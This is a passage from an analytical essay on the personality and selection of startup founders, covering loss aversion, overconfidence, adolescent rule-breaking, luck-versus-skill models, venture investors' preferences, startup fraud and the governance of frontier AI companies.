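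The gambles separated risk aversion from loss aversion, which people often confuse. Someone who chooses a certain €10 over a coin toss that pays €22 or nothing is risk averse, since the toss is worth €11 on average and can't leave them poorer. Many people also refuse a coin toss that would win them €15 or lose them €10. It is worth €2.50 on average, but losing €10 bothers them more than winning €15 pleases them. Economists call this loss aversion and often express it as λ (lambda), the weight a person gives to a loss relative to an equal gain. Someone with a λ of 2 would want a possible win of at least €20 before risking €10 on a coin toss, while someone with a λ of 1.2 would accept €12.

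Entrepreneurs described themselves as more willing to take risks than managers and employees did. But in the gambles, they were no less risk-averse than managers, and their attitude to unknown odds was not unusual. They differed only in being less averse to losses. Koudstaal and colleagues suggest that people who call themselves risk-takers may partly mean that they are willing to lose something.

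This contradicts the idea of the founder as a gambler who loves risk for its own sake. Low loss aversion could matter more for an extreme act that puts a person's existing wealth and status at risk. But the experiment involved modest sums and mostly ordinary businesses, and calmness about losing €10 may not extend to the risk of prison.

Optimism is another reason why people start companies that usually fail. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Eighty-one percent put their chances of success at seven in ten or better, and 33 percent put them at ten in ten. They were less optimistic about other businesses like their own. Poorly prepared owners were as optimistic as well-prepared ones, which suggests that the owners did not base their estimates on a careful look at their own situation.

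The true odds depend on the type of business and on what counts as success. Some of these owners may have been right to be confident, but they can't nearly all have been right. As a rough comparison, McCarthy and colleagues cite a study of 775 Canadian startups with outside investment, of which only 35 percent were still operating seven years later. The survey's timing is also a weakness, because the owners had already committed their money, and most people would rather believe that a big decision was a good one. Starting a business may therefore have caused some of their optimism.

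Confidence may also help a business. ETLA's *Personality Predicts Entrepreneurial Success* (2023), which uses 20 years of Finnish register data, found that self-confident people were more likely to become entrepreneurs. Their businesses survived longer, and their entrepreneurial income was 6 to 20 percent higher. ETLA notes that self-confidence can change, so it may not be the fixed trait people usually mean by a founder's character.

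The experiment and the survey suggest that many founders accept long odds because they overestimate their chances and because a possible loss deters them less than it would deter other people. Neither attitude requires a lack of concern for others. Even an overconfident leader who cares about others can be dangerous, for example by sincerely believing that nobody else can be trusted with a powerful technology.

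### Traits measured in youth

Tests and surveys from adolescence avoid the problem that running a company might change a person. *Born to Create and Lead?* (Kari, Leucht and colleagues, 2023) uses tests that the Finnish military gives conscripts at about 19, covering roughly 80 percent of Finnish men born between 1962 and 1979. It links the results to company records from 2007 to 2020 and counts people as founders if they initially owned at least a third of a joint-stock company. This definition is better than self-employment, which also includes people who simply work for themselves.

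Future founders were more intelligent and extraverted than other men. When Kari and colleagues held the other traits constant, founders had more energy, a stronger wish to lead and better arithmetic, but lower verbal intelligence and less tendency to think before acting. They did not differ notably in self-confidence, unlike in ETLA's result, perhaps because Kari and colleagues also controlled for leadership motivation and energy. Managers hired from outside scored higher than founders on most traits. In the Swedish conscript data, too, founders were less exceptional than some of the people companies chose to run them.

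Founders were also more likely to have received a speeding ticket. Kari and colleagues use tickets as a sign of risk tolerance, but a ticket also shows a willingness to break rules. Tickets are less useful than the conscript tests for establishing whether these traits came before the company, because the tickets date from 1987 to 2019 and a busy founder may drive more.

In *Born entrepreneurs?*, a smaller study of adolescent personality, Viinikainen, Heineck and colleagues (2017) examined aggression, leadership, responsibility and energy. They reported a significant association between leadership and later entrepreneurship.

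Levine and Rubinstein's *Smart and Illicit* (2017) provides the best evidence that some founders broke rules long before they had a company. It uses an American survey that has followed people born between 1957 and 1964 since their youth. Early on, participants answered questions about misbehaviour such as skipping school, using drugs, shoplifting and fighting. Levine and Rubinstein combined the answers into an index of illicit activity and compared it with the participants' later work. They split the self-employed into those who had incorporated their business, which makes it legally distinct from its owner, and those who had not. Incorporation makes most sense for people who want to borrow, attract investors or take on large risks, so it roughly distinguishes entrepreneurs from other self-employed people, such as plumbers.

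As teenagers, people who later ran incorporated businesses scored higher on aptitude tests, had more self-esteem and engaged in more illicit activity than other people. The combination of high aptitude and rule-breaking was particularly important for predicting who became an entrepreneur and for explaining why entrepreneurs earned more. Many also came from well-off families, which can protect teenagers from the consequences of getting caught.

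This result fits the picture of the ruthless founder better than any finding from the Big Five studies. Participants reported their own acts, whereas a program estimated the Big Five scores. The result also resembles the finding that executives with legal infractions were more likely to commit accounting fraud. But the index mixes acts that hurt someone, such as theft and assault, with acts that mainly defy authority, such as skipping school or smoking marijuana. A bright teenager who ignores pointless rules may later ignore important ones, or may instead question how an industry works. To find out which is more common, researchers would need to score the harmful acts separately and follow the same people's conduct after they became founders.

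## Models of selection when a few companies earn most of the returns

Venture capital funds make most of their money from the few startups that become very large, a pattern investors call power-law returns. This pattern could affect which founders succeed. A founder who takes extreme risks will usually do worse than a careful one, but the careful founder may have almost no chance of an extraordinary result.

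*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which many firms compete to come first. Each firm's result is a random draw from its own bell curve. As the number of competitors grows, a firm's average matters less to its chance of coming first, and the winner is likely to be the firm whose results vary most. Weak firms therefore have a reason to take excessive risks, because they could not come first any other way.

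In investment contests too, a portfolio with a lower expected score can be more likely to win a top rank. *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) compares portfolios that someone could have entered in a year-long competition. A baseline portfolio with an expected score of 2.96 had a better chance of a top rank than one designed to give the best return for its risk, which had an expected score of 6.37.

### A worked example

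Suppose that 90 percent of founders are cautious and 10 percent are bold. Cautious founders' results have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Bold founders' results have a lower average, −0.5, but a larger standard deviation, 1.5. The average bold founder does worse than 69 percent of cautious founders.

To find how many founders in each group exceed a threshold, standardise the threshold using that group's average and standard deviation. A result of 3 is three standard deviations above the average for cautious founders, and 0.13 percent of them exceed it. For bold founders it is only 3.5 / 1.5 = 2.33 standard deviations above the average, and 0.98 percent exceed it. Among 100,000 founders, the numbers are:

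| Result above | Cautious founders | Bold founders | Bold founders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45,000 | 3,694 | 8% |
| 1 | 14,279 | 1,587 | 10% |
| 2 | 2,048 | 478 | 19% |
| 3 | 121 | 98 | 45% |
| 4 | 3 | 13 | 83% |

Boldness is a handicap when the threshold is below 1 and makes no difference at 1. Above 1, it is an advantage that grows as the threshold rises.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how much more the bold founders' results vary. If their standard deviation were 1.2 instead of 1.5, they would make up only 13 percent of the winners above 3. There is little empirical evidence on how large the difference is. The closest is Chatterjee and Hambrick's finding that technology companies with narcissistic CEOs had bigger wins and bigger losses but did no better or worse on average.

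### From boldness to narcissism

Even strong selection for boldness may have little effect on a personality trait only loosely related to it. Suppose bold founders are on average 0.3 standard deviations more narcissistic than cautious ones. Bold founders make up 10 percent of all founders and 45 percent of the winners above 3, so the winners' average narcissism is higher than that of all founders by (0.45 − 0.10) × 0.3, or about 0.1 standard deviations. The typical winner would be more narcissistic than about 54 percent of founders.

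The difference is larger at the extreme but still modest. About 2.3 percent of all founders would score more than two standard deviations above the founders' average on narcissism, compared with about 3 percent of the winners.

A stronger link between narcissism and boldness would enlarge the effect. If bold founders were one standard deviation more narcissistic, the winners above 3 would average 0.35 standard deviations above the average for all founders. But Chatterjee and Hambrick found that narcissistic CEOs spent no more than others on risky investments overall, which suggests that the link is not that strong. Narcissism could also help founders in ways unrelated to risk, for example by making them more persuasive recruiters. In that case winners would be more narcissistic than this model predicts.

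Repeated rounds of selection can also enlarge the effect if only very high results survive each round. Suppose founders must get a result above 2 three times, with new luck each time. Bold founders would make up 19 percent of those left after one round, 33 percent after two and 51 percent after three. If founders only had to stay above 0 each time, the bold share would fall to 8, 6 and 4 percent. This second case is closer to the selection faced by a founder who has to avoid bankruptcy every year for a decade than by one who needs a single enormous success. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) cites earlier work showing that selection can eliminate practices with highly variable results even when their average is high.

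Assuming a bell curve may also exaggerate the effect. On a bell curve, extreme results become rare so quickly that the group with more spread eventually supplies nearly all of them. In a power law, doubling the threshold always divides the number of winners by the same factor. If that factor is four for both groups, and bold founders' results are 1.5 times as spread out, they are 1.5² = 2.25 times as likely as cautious founders to exceed any very high threshold. They would make up 20 percent of the winners however high the threshold went, and the winners' narcissism would be only 0.03 standard deviations above the founders' average. Bold founders would eventually supply nearly all the winners only if boldness also made the factor smaller, so that their chances fell more slowly as the threshold rose.

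### Success as a sign of poor judgement

Bold people may also succeed because they misjudge the odds. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, use a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal* to argue that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event may be a poor forecaster. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who consider all the available information seldom predict extreme events, because such events are rare. People who overreact to a single signal predict them more often, so they are more likely to be right when one happens.

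Suppose inflation differs from its normal level by a random amount with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Two forecasters see a clue that equals the true difference plus an error, which also has a standard deviation of one point. Since half the variance in the clue is error, the best forecast of the difference is half the clue. The careful forecaster halves the clue, while the overreacting forecaster uses all of it.

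When inflation is more than two points above normal, the overreacting forecaster predicts this about 64 percent of the time and the careful one about 6 percent. But the overreacting forecaster's errors are typically about 40 percent larger, and more than four in five of their predictions of very high inflation are wrong. Someone who judged the two only by their correct predictions of extremes would therefore hire the less accurate one.

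Denrell and Fang also studied three years of published forecasts of interest rates and inflation. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the forecasters who became famous for going against the consensus had the worst long-term records. Sung Won Sohn, for example, correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low. He credited a conversation with a Californian manufacturer who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two preceding periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters. In the laboratory, the people who made wild predictions tended to be nonconformists with a tolerance for risk.

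Denrell applies the same reasoning to entrepreneurs, whose one big success may be the exception among many failures. The comparison is imperfect because a founder who believes in an unlikely product can work to make it succeed, while a forecaster cannot change inflation. The payoffs also differ, since every large error hurts a forecaster's record, but an investor who backs a startup can lose only the money invested and may gain many times as much. A founder with poor judgement could therefore still be a good investment.

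### Why the top performers may not be the most able

Denrell and Liu (2012) argue in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that the people with the best results may not be the most skilled, even if everyone judges the odds correctly. In some settings, early success brings attention, money and further success, so small differences in luck grow into large differences in results. An extreme result is therefore a sign that the person worked in such a setting.

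Suppose each person's result is their skill plus their luck, and skill has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the people work in calm settings, where luck also has a standard deviation of 1, and half work in volatile ones, where it has a standard deviation of 5. Someone with a result of 2 has a 59 percent chance of working in a calm setting, where results are a good guide to skill. People with this result have an average skill of 0.62. Someone with a result of 5 almost certainly works in a volatile setting, and people with that result have an average skill of only 0.22.

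Liu and Tsay report evidence for this pattern from 8,297 musical acts on the American Billboard charts between 1980 and 2008. When an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked on average at about 40th to 45th place. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th did best with their next single. But public taste may vary more than skill in business does, and a musician cannot buy a rival's song the way a large company can buy a competitor.

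Selection over a long period does not necessarily favour skilled firms over lucky ones. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens simulated an industry of 50 firms, half of them highly skilled. Each firm's result was the sum of its skill, which was one point higher for the skilled firms, and a luck term that it kept for life. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck followed a bell curve. But when luck had a long tail, so that extremely good luck was possible, the share rose at first and then fell back towards half.

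This happens because one point of skill hardly matters once survival requires an enormous result. When luck follows a bell curve, 94 percent of firms with results above 3 are highly skilled. With the simulation's long-tailed luck, the figure is 59 percent above 3 and 53 percent above 10. But if firms get new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms among the survivors rises whatever the shape of the tail, because each period is a separate test. Success with several unrelated companies is therefore better evidence of a founder's skill than a single company that has remained highly successful for 20 years.

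Early luck can also have lasting effects when an organisation selects people as well as it can. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) models an organisation that compares two people over two stages to choose the abler one, seeing only who did better at each stage. Its best policy is to give the winner of the first stage an advantage in the second, even when luck almost entirely decides the first. If luck follows a bell curve, being lucky early and unlucky later gives a better chance of selection than the reverse. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Harvard Business Review's interview with Denrell, makes the simpler point that a firm that had a lucky year starts the next with an advantage.

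Successful founders can still be skilled. Liu and Tsay also describe a 1977 model by March in which several rounds of selection remove the least able people. The survivors are all very capable and differ little in ability, so which of them rises furthest depends on luck. The founder of a giant company could therefore be far more able than the average person but no more able than hundreds of founders whose companies stayed small.

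### What a startup stake is worth to its founder

Selection also occurs when people decide whether to start a company. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, studied what founders of venture-backed companies earned over about 20 years. These founders accept a below-market salary and a share of the company, which they can turn into cash only if the company goes public or another company buys it. An investor can spread money over many startups, but a founder has most of their wealth and several years of work in one.

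The founders received an average of $5.8 million when they sold or listed their companies, but almost three-quarters received nothing, and a few received more than a billion dollars. Hall and Woodward calculated the gamble's certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed sum a person would consider equally good. By this measure, founding a company was worth only slightly more than a safe salaried job to someone with a fairly ordinary aversion to risk.

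A simplified gamble shows how an average of millions can be worth so little. Suppose a founder with savings of $200,000 has a one-in-four chance of receiving $23.2 million and otherwise gets nothing, so the average payoff is $5.8 million. Economists often describe an aversion to risk like the one Hall and Woodward assumed by giving wealth *W* a value of −1/*W*. Each further million then adds less to the value than the one before. With wealth in millions of dollars, the average value of the gamble is

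0.75 × (−1/0.2) + 0.25 × (−1/23.4) ≈ −3.76.

Guaranteed wealth of about $266,000 has the same value, so the stake is worth about $66,000 to this founder. That may not cover the salary they give up.

Several kinds of people would value the stake more highly. Someone half as averse to risk would value it at about $460,000. A founder who wrongly believed that the odds were even would value it at about $200,000, without being any more willing to take risks. A founder who already had $5 million would value it at about $1.3 million. This fits Levine and Rubinstein's finding that many entrepreneurs come from well-off families. Others may start companies because they want control, fame or a chance to build something, which a calculation based on money leaves out.

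Hall and Woodward's result therefore shows that ordinary financial caution should deter many potential founders, but it does not show which of these traits the undeterred founders have. In the Dutch experiment with real gambles, entrepreneurs were no less risk-averse than managers. This is some evidence against risk tolerance as the main explanation, though most of these entrepreneurs did not face the extreme odds of a venture-backed startup.

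### Telling luck, risk tolerance, skill and grandiosity apart

Luck, risk tolerance, skill and grandiosity can each explain how a founder became famous, but these explanations lead to different predictions about the founders who failed and about what happens next. Grandiosity, the self-admiring side of narcissism, might help by making a founder willing to try something with very poor odds, or by making investors, staff and customers more willing to support the company.

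| What competition selects for | How winners differ from other founders before they start | What else we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | Hardly at all | Winners' later, unrelated companies do no better than other founders' |
| Risk tolerance | More willing to accept known odds | Risk-tolerant founders are also common among the worst failures |
| Skill | Abler or better prepared | Skilled founders do better on average and succeed again |
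| Grandiosity | More self-admiring, even at the same level of risk tolerance | Grandiose founders attract more money and staff than their businesses merit |

Researchers could compare these predictions if they measured narcissism, callousness, ability, risk tolerance and beliefs about the odds before people started companies, and then followed everyone, including those who failed. The Nordic conscript records come closest, but the tests did not measure narcissism or callousness. A founder's later companies would help separate skill from luck, but imperfectly, because a founder with one success has more money, better contacts and a famous name. Researchers would also need an estimate of each company's prospects from people who had never met the founder. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a grandiose founder had raised more money through charm or because the business was better.

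In the worked example, winners above 3 were about 0.1 standard deviations more narcissistic than all founders, a difference that would be very hard to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, researchers would need personality scores for about 725 winners. Only 22 founders in 10,000 exceed 3, so researchers would have to test about 330,000 founders in advance.

Luck is easier to test for among investors, because each makes many investments. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) used Crunchbase records of 26,522 startups and 8,249 investors in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* For each investor, they built 1,000 imaginary portfolios by replacing every investment with a random one from the same year, industry and region. They scored each startup by dividing the amount it raised in its next round by the amount raised in the current one. Startups that raised nothing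 within three years scored zero.

The real portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to have very high scores, and even the best real portfolio scored no higher than chance would produce for the top one among so many investors. Real portfolios were slightly less likely to score zero, so some investors may be able to avoid failures, though a company that needs no more money also scores zero. The random portfolios contained only startups that venture capitalists had already backed, so investors might still be good at rejecting hopeless applicants. The amount a company raises is also not the same as the profit its investors make.

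We would expect results like these if the biggest successes were mostly luck. We would also expect them if some founders' traits greatly improved their chances, but investors either could not recognise those traits or all recognised them and competed for the same founders. Knicker and colleagues did not measure founders' personalities, so their results cannot separate these possibilities.

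## What venture investors choose, reward and tolerate in founders

Founders who hope to build a giant company usually need venture capital, so venture capitalists' tastes could favour some personalities over others. Those tastes depend partly on how few investments pay off. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) cites figures that Chris Dixon of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz published in 2015, from an institution that had invested in many venture funds. About 6 percent of the investments earned about 60 percent of the returns. The best investment in a successful fund returned about 20 times the money invested, and the best in one of the top funds about 70 times. The top funds also had more money-losing investments than other funds.

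More recent figures cover whole funds rather than single investments. Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Fund Performance Analysis Reveals Industry Remains Top-Heavy* (2026) reports end-of-2025 data from Carta, which keeps ownership records for startups and funds. The median fund started in 2021 had earned 1.4 percent a year after fees, and the median for 2022 was 0.7 percent. But funds that held even one or two unusually successful companies had exceptional results despite their failed investments. These funds are young, and their returns may still rise.

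Suppose a fund invests equally in 20 startups. If 19 fail and one returns 60 times the money invested in it, the fund triples its investors' money. If one of the 19 had doubled the fund's investment instead of failing, the overall return would have risen only from 3 times to 3.1 times, so a founder who offers a safe, modest success is of little use to the fund. Fund managers also typically keep 20 percent of the profits without sharing the losses, which gives them another reason to prefer long shots.

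### Charm wins money and hostility loses it

In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. The investors considered the management team somewhat more important than the product or technology when choosing investments. VentureBeat's *Jockeys trump horses in race to secure VC funding*, by one of the researchers, reports that 95 percent named the team as an important factor. A good team can be an experienced one, so these findings don't necessarily show that investors favor narcissists. But according to Columbia Business School, most investors judge founders' personalities by instinct, which gives persuasive founders an opportunity to sway them.

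In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2025) used software to score founders' facial expressions, voices and words in more than 1,000 videos that startups had submitted to five American accelerators, which make small investments in very young companies. Teams whose delivery was one standard deviation more positive, meaning warmer and more enthusiastic, had roughly an 11.5 percent chance of funding instead of 8.5 percent. However, teams that talked about their own ability or competitiveness did worse, according to VoxEU's *Persuading investors*. Self-praise, which we might expect from a narcissist, seems to have put these investors off.

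Among the funded startups, those with more positive pitches performed worse. Hu and Ma think investors had accepted weaker businesses from enthusiastic teams. Hu and Ma also asked MBA students to watch ten pitches, decide which startups to invest in and estimate each one's chance of success. The students wrongly expected the more positive teams to do better, and this mistake accounted for 82 percent of the relationship between delivery and investment. The rest came from students preferring positive pitches regardless of expected success.

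Sanchez-Ruiz, Blake and colleagues (2025), in *Courting the Sharks*, studied narcissism directly in 789 pitches from *Shark Tank*, an American television programme in which founders ask wealthy investors for money. Professional psychologists scored each founder on two sides of narcissism, admiration (winning praise through charm and grand plans) and rivalry (putting other people down). Founders were more likely to get funding if they scored high in admiration and less likely if they scored high in rivalry.

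In *What I learned from analyzing 789 'Shark Tank' pitches*, Sanchez Ruiz reports that rivalry hurt founders even when they had a solid business plan. But psychologists scored the same conversation that decided the deal, so some founders may have become defensive because the investors were already losing interest. Television producers also have reasons to choose and edit pitches for drama, and Sanchez Ruiz wants to repeat the research in private meetings.

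In crowdfunding, narcissism can backfire. *Fund me, I am fabulous!* (2020) covers 59,538 Kickstarter campaigns and finds that more narcissistic entrepreneurs were less likely to reach their funding goal. SKEMA's *How narcissism prevents successful crowdfunding campaigns* describes research in which narcissistic entrepreneurs did worse even though they set lower goals and allowed themselves more time. That research measured narcissism by how often people wrote "I" or "my", which Carey and colleagues found to be almost unrelated to narcissism, so its results may instead reflect backers' dislike of self-centred writing.

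Other crowdfunding studies found that moderate narcissism worked best. Anglin, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) analysed the language of 1,863 campaigns and ran an experiment, which showed that narcissistic language helped up to a point and then hurt. The Herald's *Narcissists have crowdfunding success* reports a study that found the same pattern in campaigns that sold investors a share of the company. In that study, signs of psychopathy lowered the chance of funding, and Machiavellianism made no difference.

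These studies measure behaviour in front of an audience. They suggest that investors reward the outgoing side of narcissism and reject open hostility, which fits Freiberg and Matz's finding that agreeable founders were slightly more likely to raise money. A callous founder who stays pleasant throughout a meeting could still win investors over. In Babiak's study, managers with high psychopathy scores got better ratings for communication than their colleagues.

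### Investors want more risk than founders do

Broughman and Wansley argue that venture capitalists have to persuade founders to take more risk, because founders have most of their wealth in one startup and are more cautious than their investors. Since the 1990s, economists have mostly described venture capitalists as monitors who sit on the board, provide money in stages and replace founders who perform badly. Broughman and Wansley think this account gets the difference in risk appetite backwards.

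Investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders receive anything. Suppose investors have paid $50 million for half a company, and the founders own the other half. The founders can sell the company for $60 million, or continue with a one-in-five chance that it will be worth $1 billion and otherwise get nothing.

If they sell, the investors get back their $50 million and the founders get $10 million. With ordinary shares, the founders would have got $30 million. If the company reaches $1 billion, the investors exchange their preferred shares for ordinary ones and each side gets $500 million. The investors' average return from continuing is $100 million, twice what they get from selling. The preferred shares make selling less attractive to the founders, but a cautious founder might still take the $10 million.

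Investors can make the gamble easier to accept by letting founders sell some of their shares early. In the simplified gamble based on Hall and Woodward's study, a founder with savings of $200,000 valued a one-in-four chance of $23.2 million at about $66,000. If that founder sells a fifth of the stake for $1 million, the remaining four-fifths are worth about $368,000 to them. The founder is still just as averse to risk, but the cash makes failure less damaging. A partner at a Silicon Valley law firm estimated in 2021 that half of first and second major funding rounds included some early cash for founders.

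Investors also offer founders job security while a company struggles and protection if it fails, such as a job at a larger firm. They can't write a contract that promises these things in exchange for boldness, so they build a reputation as "founder friendly", and founders trust them to keep their promises.

Investors can also push founders more directly. Parker Conrad, who ran the insurance startup Zenefits, told an investor on his board that he planned to hire 20 salespeople by the end of 2014. The investor replied that the target should be five times higher. Zenefits later let unlicensed salespeople sell insurance, which is a felony in Washington state. The pressure to grow made ignoring the rules more tempting, though it may not have caused the violations.

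If Broughman and Wansley are right, some founders take huge risks because investors offer them early cash and a soft landing if the company fails. This would help explain why the Dutch entrepreneurs in Koudstaal and colleagues' experiment were no less risk-averse than managers. It would also mean that we can't infer much about a founder's character from a reckless business strategy. These founders may not be as bold about grabbing power, because they wouldn't have the same incentives or protection.

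Broughman and Wansley support their theory with a formal model, industry trends and well-known cases, but they did not measure founders' attitudes to risk. Some of the same trends would appear if investors were simply competing for popular startups. Broughman and Wansley also accept that investors look for risk-tolerant founders to begin with, so selection and incentives probably work together.

### Forces against extreme founders

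Professional managers used to replace many founders as CEO. In a study from the mid-1990s, 40 percent of founders who ran young technology companies had lost the CEO's job within 40 months. Among startups that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, only about 15 percent had brought in an outside CEO within four years. The samples differ, but other evidence also suggests that founders have gained power. Between 2002 and 2017, the share of boards that investors controlled after the first major funding round fell from 37 to 10 percent. The venture firm Founders Fund has announced that it will not replace founders.

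This probably weakens selection against difficult founders, though boards don't always choose a better replacement. Hu and Ma cite a study by Kaplan and Sorensen in which boards gave too much weight to interpersonal skill when hiring CEOs. At venture-backed companies, CEOs with more of this skill later performed worse.

Investors can also reject a founder after due diligence, the investigation they carry out before investing. But in a competitive market, a slow or suspicious investor may lose the deal. Aran and Packin (2025), in *Due Diligence Dilemma*, argue that each firm therefore has a reason to hurry and rely on other firms' checks, with the result that nobody checks properly if every firm does this.

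Employees can restrain a founder by resigning or talking to journalists, but resignations seem to work only if investors think they threaten the company's growth. The cybersecurity company Tanium lost nine senior executives over the behaviour of one of its founders, who frequently called workers stupid or fat, according to Bloomberg. Yet a few months later, the board approved $100 million of early share sales, half of it for his father, who is also a co-founder.

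Reputation restrains investors at least as much as it restrains founders. Venture capitalists who sue founders go on to make fewer investments and raise smaller funds. After Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's CEO, the venture firm Benchmark sued to remove him from the company's board, and one founder then said he would not take Benchmark's money. Lawsuits may still be more common than these consequences suggest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era* reports that about 25 percent of active venture firms in its sample were involved in at least one lawsuit between 2014 and mid-2025, but this figure is not limited to lawsuits against founders.

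### When the checks fail

In *Private Company Lies*, Pollman (2020) explains why startups can deceive people for years. Antifraud law covers private companies, but most cases involve publicly traded ones. Private companies also face less scrutiny and disclose less. Pollman argues that their founders have the pressure, the opportunity and the excuses that encourage fraud.

Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos at 19 and raised more than $700 million. Many venture capitalists refused to invest when Holmes would not explain the technology, so due diligence worked to some extent, but other wealthy investors put in money anyway. Holmes and another executive told investors that Theranos would earn more than $100 million in revenue in 2014. It earned barely $100,000 that year. Holmes also held enough votes to overrule the board. Employees eventually told the *Wall Street Journal*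 what was happening, and a jury convicted Holmes of fraud in 2022.

People who knew Holmes said she believed in a "noble mission" that justified bending the truth. This belief resembles the justifications that are part of the dark factor's definition, but an honest enthusiast could also gradually come to hold it after years of missed targets.

None of the venture investors in the cryptocurrency exchange FTX took a board seat, not even Sequoia, one of the most prestigious firms in Silicon Valley. FTX kept sloppy records and mixed customers' assets with its own, and Broughman and Wansley write that it stole billions from its customers without the investors knowing. A jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, in 2023.

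*Venture Fraud*, by Dyck, Fang and colleagues, examined fraud cases involving 654 venture-backed American startups and found that governance predicted fraud better than founders' traits did. Fraud was more common in startups with founder-friendly contracts, complicated ownership and first funding rounds in a hot market. An earlier version, with 614 startups, reported that fraud was 88 percent more likely under founder-controlled boards.

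This is a serious but not decisive challenge to explanations based on character. A study of this kind probably relies on recorded facts about founders, such as education and experience, and would miss callousness. Manipulative founders may also bargain harder for control, in which case personality explains some of the apparent effect of governance. Dyck and colleagues also found that fraudulent entrepreneurs went on, unharmed, to found new venture-backed startups, so the market does not reliably remove founders even after their dishonesty is exposed.

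### How far frontier AI leaders passed through this filter

The leaders of the best-known frontier AI developers differ in how they reached their positions and in how easily someone could remove them.

| Leader | Route | Formal control |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Founded a venture-backed startup, ran the startup incubator Y Combinator and co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit | Under a 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors, who can dismiss him |
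| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Worked as an AI researcher, including at Google and OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic | Shares 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote with six co-founders, while a trust elects most directors |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Designed games, trained in neuroscience and co-founded DeepMind, which had venture backing before Google bought it | Runs part of Alphabet, where Google's two founders hold most of the votes |
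| Elon Musk, xAI | Founded or led several companies, some with venture money, before starting xAI | Controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Founded Facebook as a student and soon raised venture money | Holds most of the votes through special shares |

Musk and Zuckerberg best match the description of the venture-backed founder, since both owe their positions to enormous success in the competition among venture-backed companies. They also have the most personal control. The board of the company that became PayPal dismissed Musk as CEO in 2000, but his later career shows that being replaced does not always stop a founder from leading again.

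Altman went through the same system, but he also spent years choosing founders, and OpenAI began with donations. Hassabis's investors sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, and he has since kept his job inside a large corporation, which presumably rewards different qualities from those venture investors look for. Amodei was already known as a researcher before he needed investors. Anthropic's investors may have cared more about his scientific record and the colleagues who came with him than about how he pitched.

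The studies of ordinary startups therefore apply more to some of these five people than to others. Five people would also be far too few to test whether venture investors select for a trait, even if we had reliable personality scores for them.

Anthropic's share structure shows how complicated formal control can be. In August 2026, Amodei owned only about 2 percent of the company, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that its leaders had never had extra voting power. The plan to sell shares to the public changed this. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (*Fortune*, October), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single "Class F" share that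 carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything. The co-founders can keep this power even after giving away most of their wealth, and each has pledged to donate 80 percent of their Anthropic equity.

Amodei can't use the Class F share alone. It lets the co-founders outvote the public, but only if most of them agree. Otherwise, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears if fewer than three co-founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. A separate share lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees include the former central banker Ben Bernanke, elect most of the directors who supervise Amodei.

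Public shareholders have little formal say, although they can refuse to provide more money. That may matter, because a *New York Times* article, republished by *The Irish Times* in November 2026, predicted that Anthropic would burn billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market. But investors have been eager to fund AI. Fortune (2026) reported that half of the $339 billion invested in American startups in 2025 went to 0.05 percent of deals, as investors concentrated their money in a few AI companies. Leaders with many willing investors can bargain for more control.

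Formal control also doesn't guarantee control in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. The company's dependence on its staff protected Altman because they supported him. A leader who lost the staff's support would be in a much weaker position, at least until AI could do most of their work.

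## Experiments on whether holding power changes behaviour

Researchers who study selection treat character as something leaders bring to the job, but holding power may also change them. If it does, a personality test taken at 18, or when a founder starts a company, could understate how badly that person will behave after ten years in charge. Powerful people could also have darker personalities on average without having been selected for them. The evidence on promotion suggested that people at the top might average a third to half a standard deviation more narcissism than the public. If years in charge raised narcissism by that much, companies that chose their CEOs by lottery would end up with equally narcissistic CEOs.

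Studies of real leaders can't easily show whether holding power changes behaviour, because people who want power may already differ from other people. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning power at random.

### The approach theory

Most of these experiments draw on a theory that Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson set out in *Power, Approach and Inhibition*, a working paper from 2000 that appeared in a journal in 2003. In their account, people with little power watch for threats and punishment, pay attention to what others want, think carefully and hold back. People with a lot of power notice rewards, feel more cheerful, think more automatically and act more freely.

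The theory is that power weakens inhibition, the restraint that stops people from acting on their motives, not that it gives them worse motives. Someone who gains power might therefore become more generous, more aggressive, or both.

### Leaders dividing money

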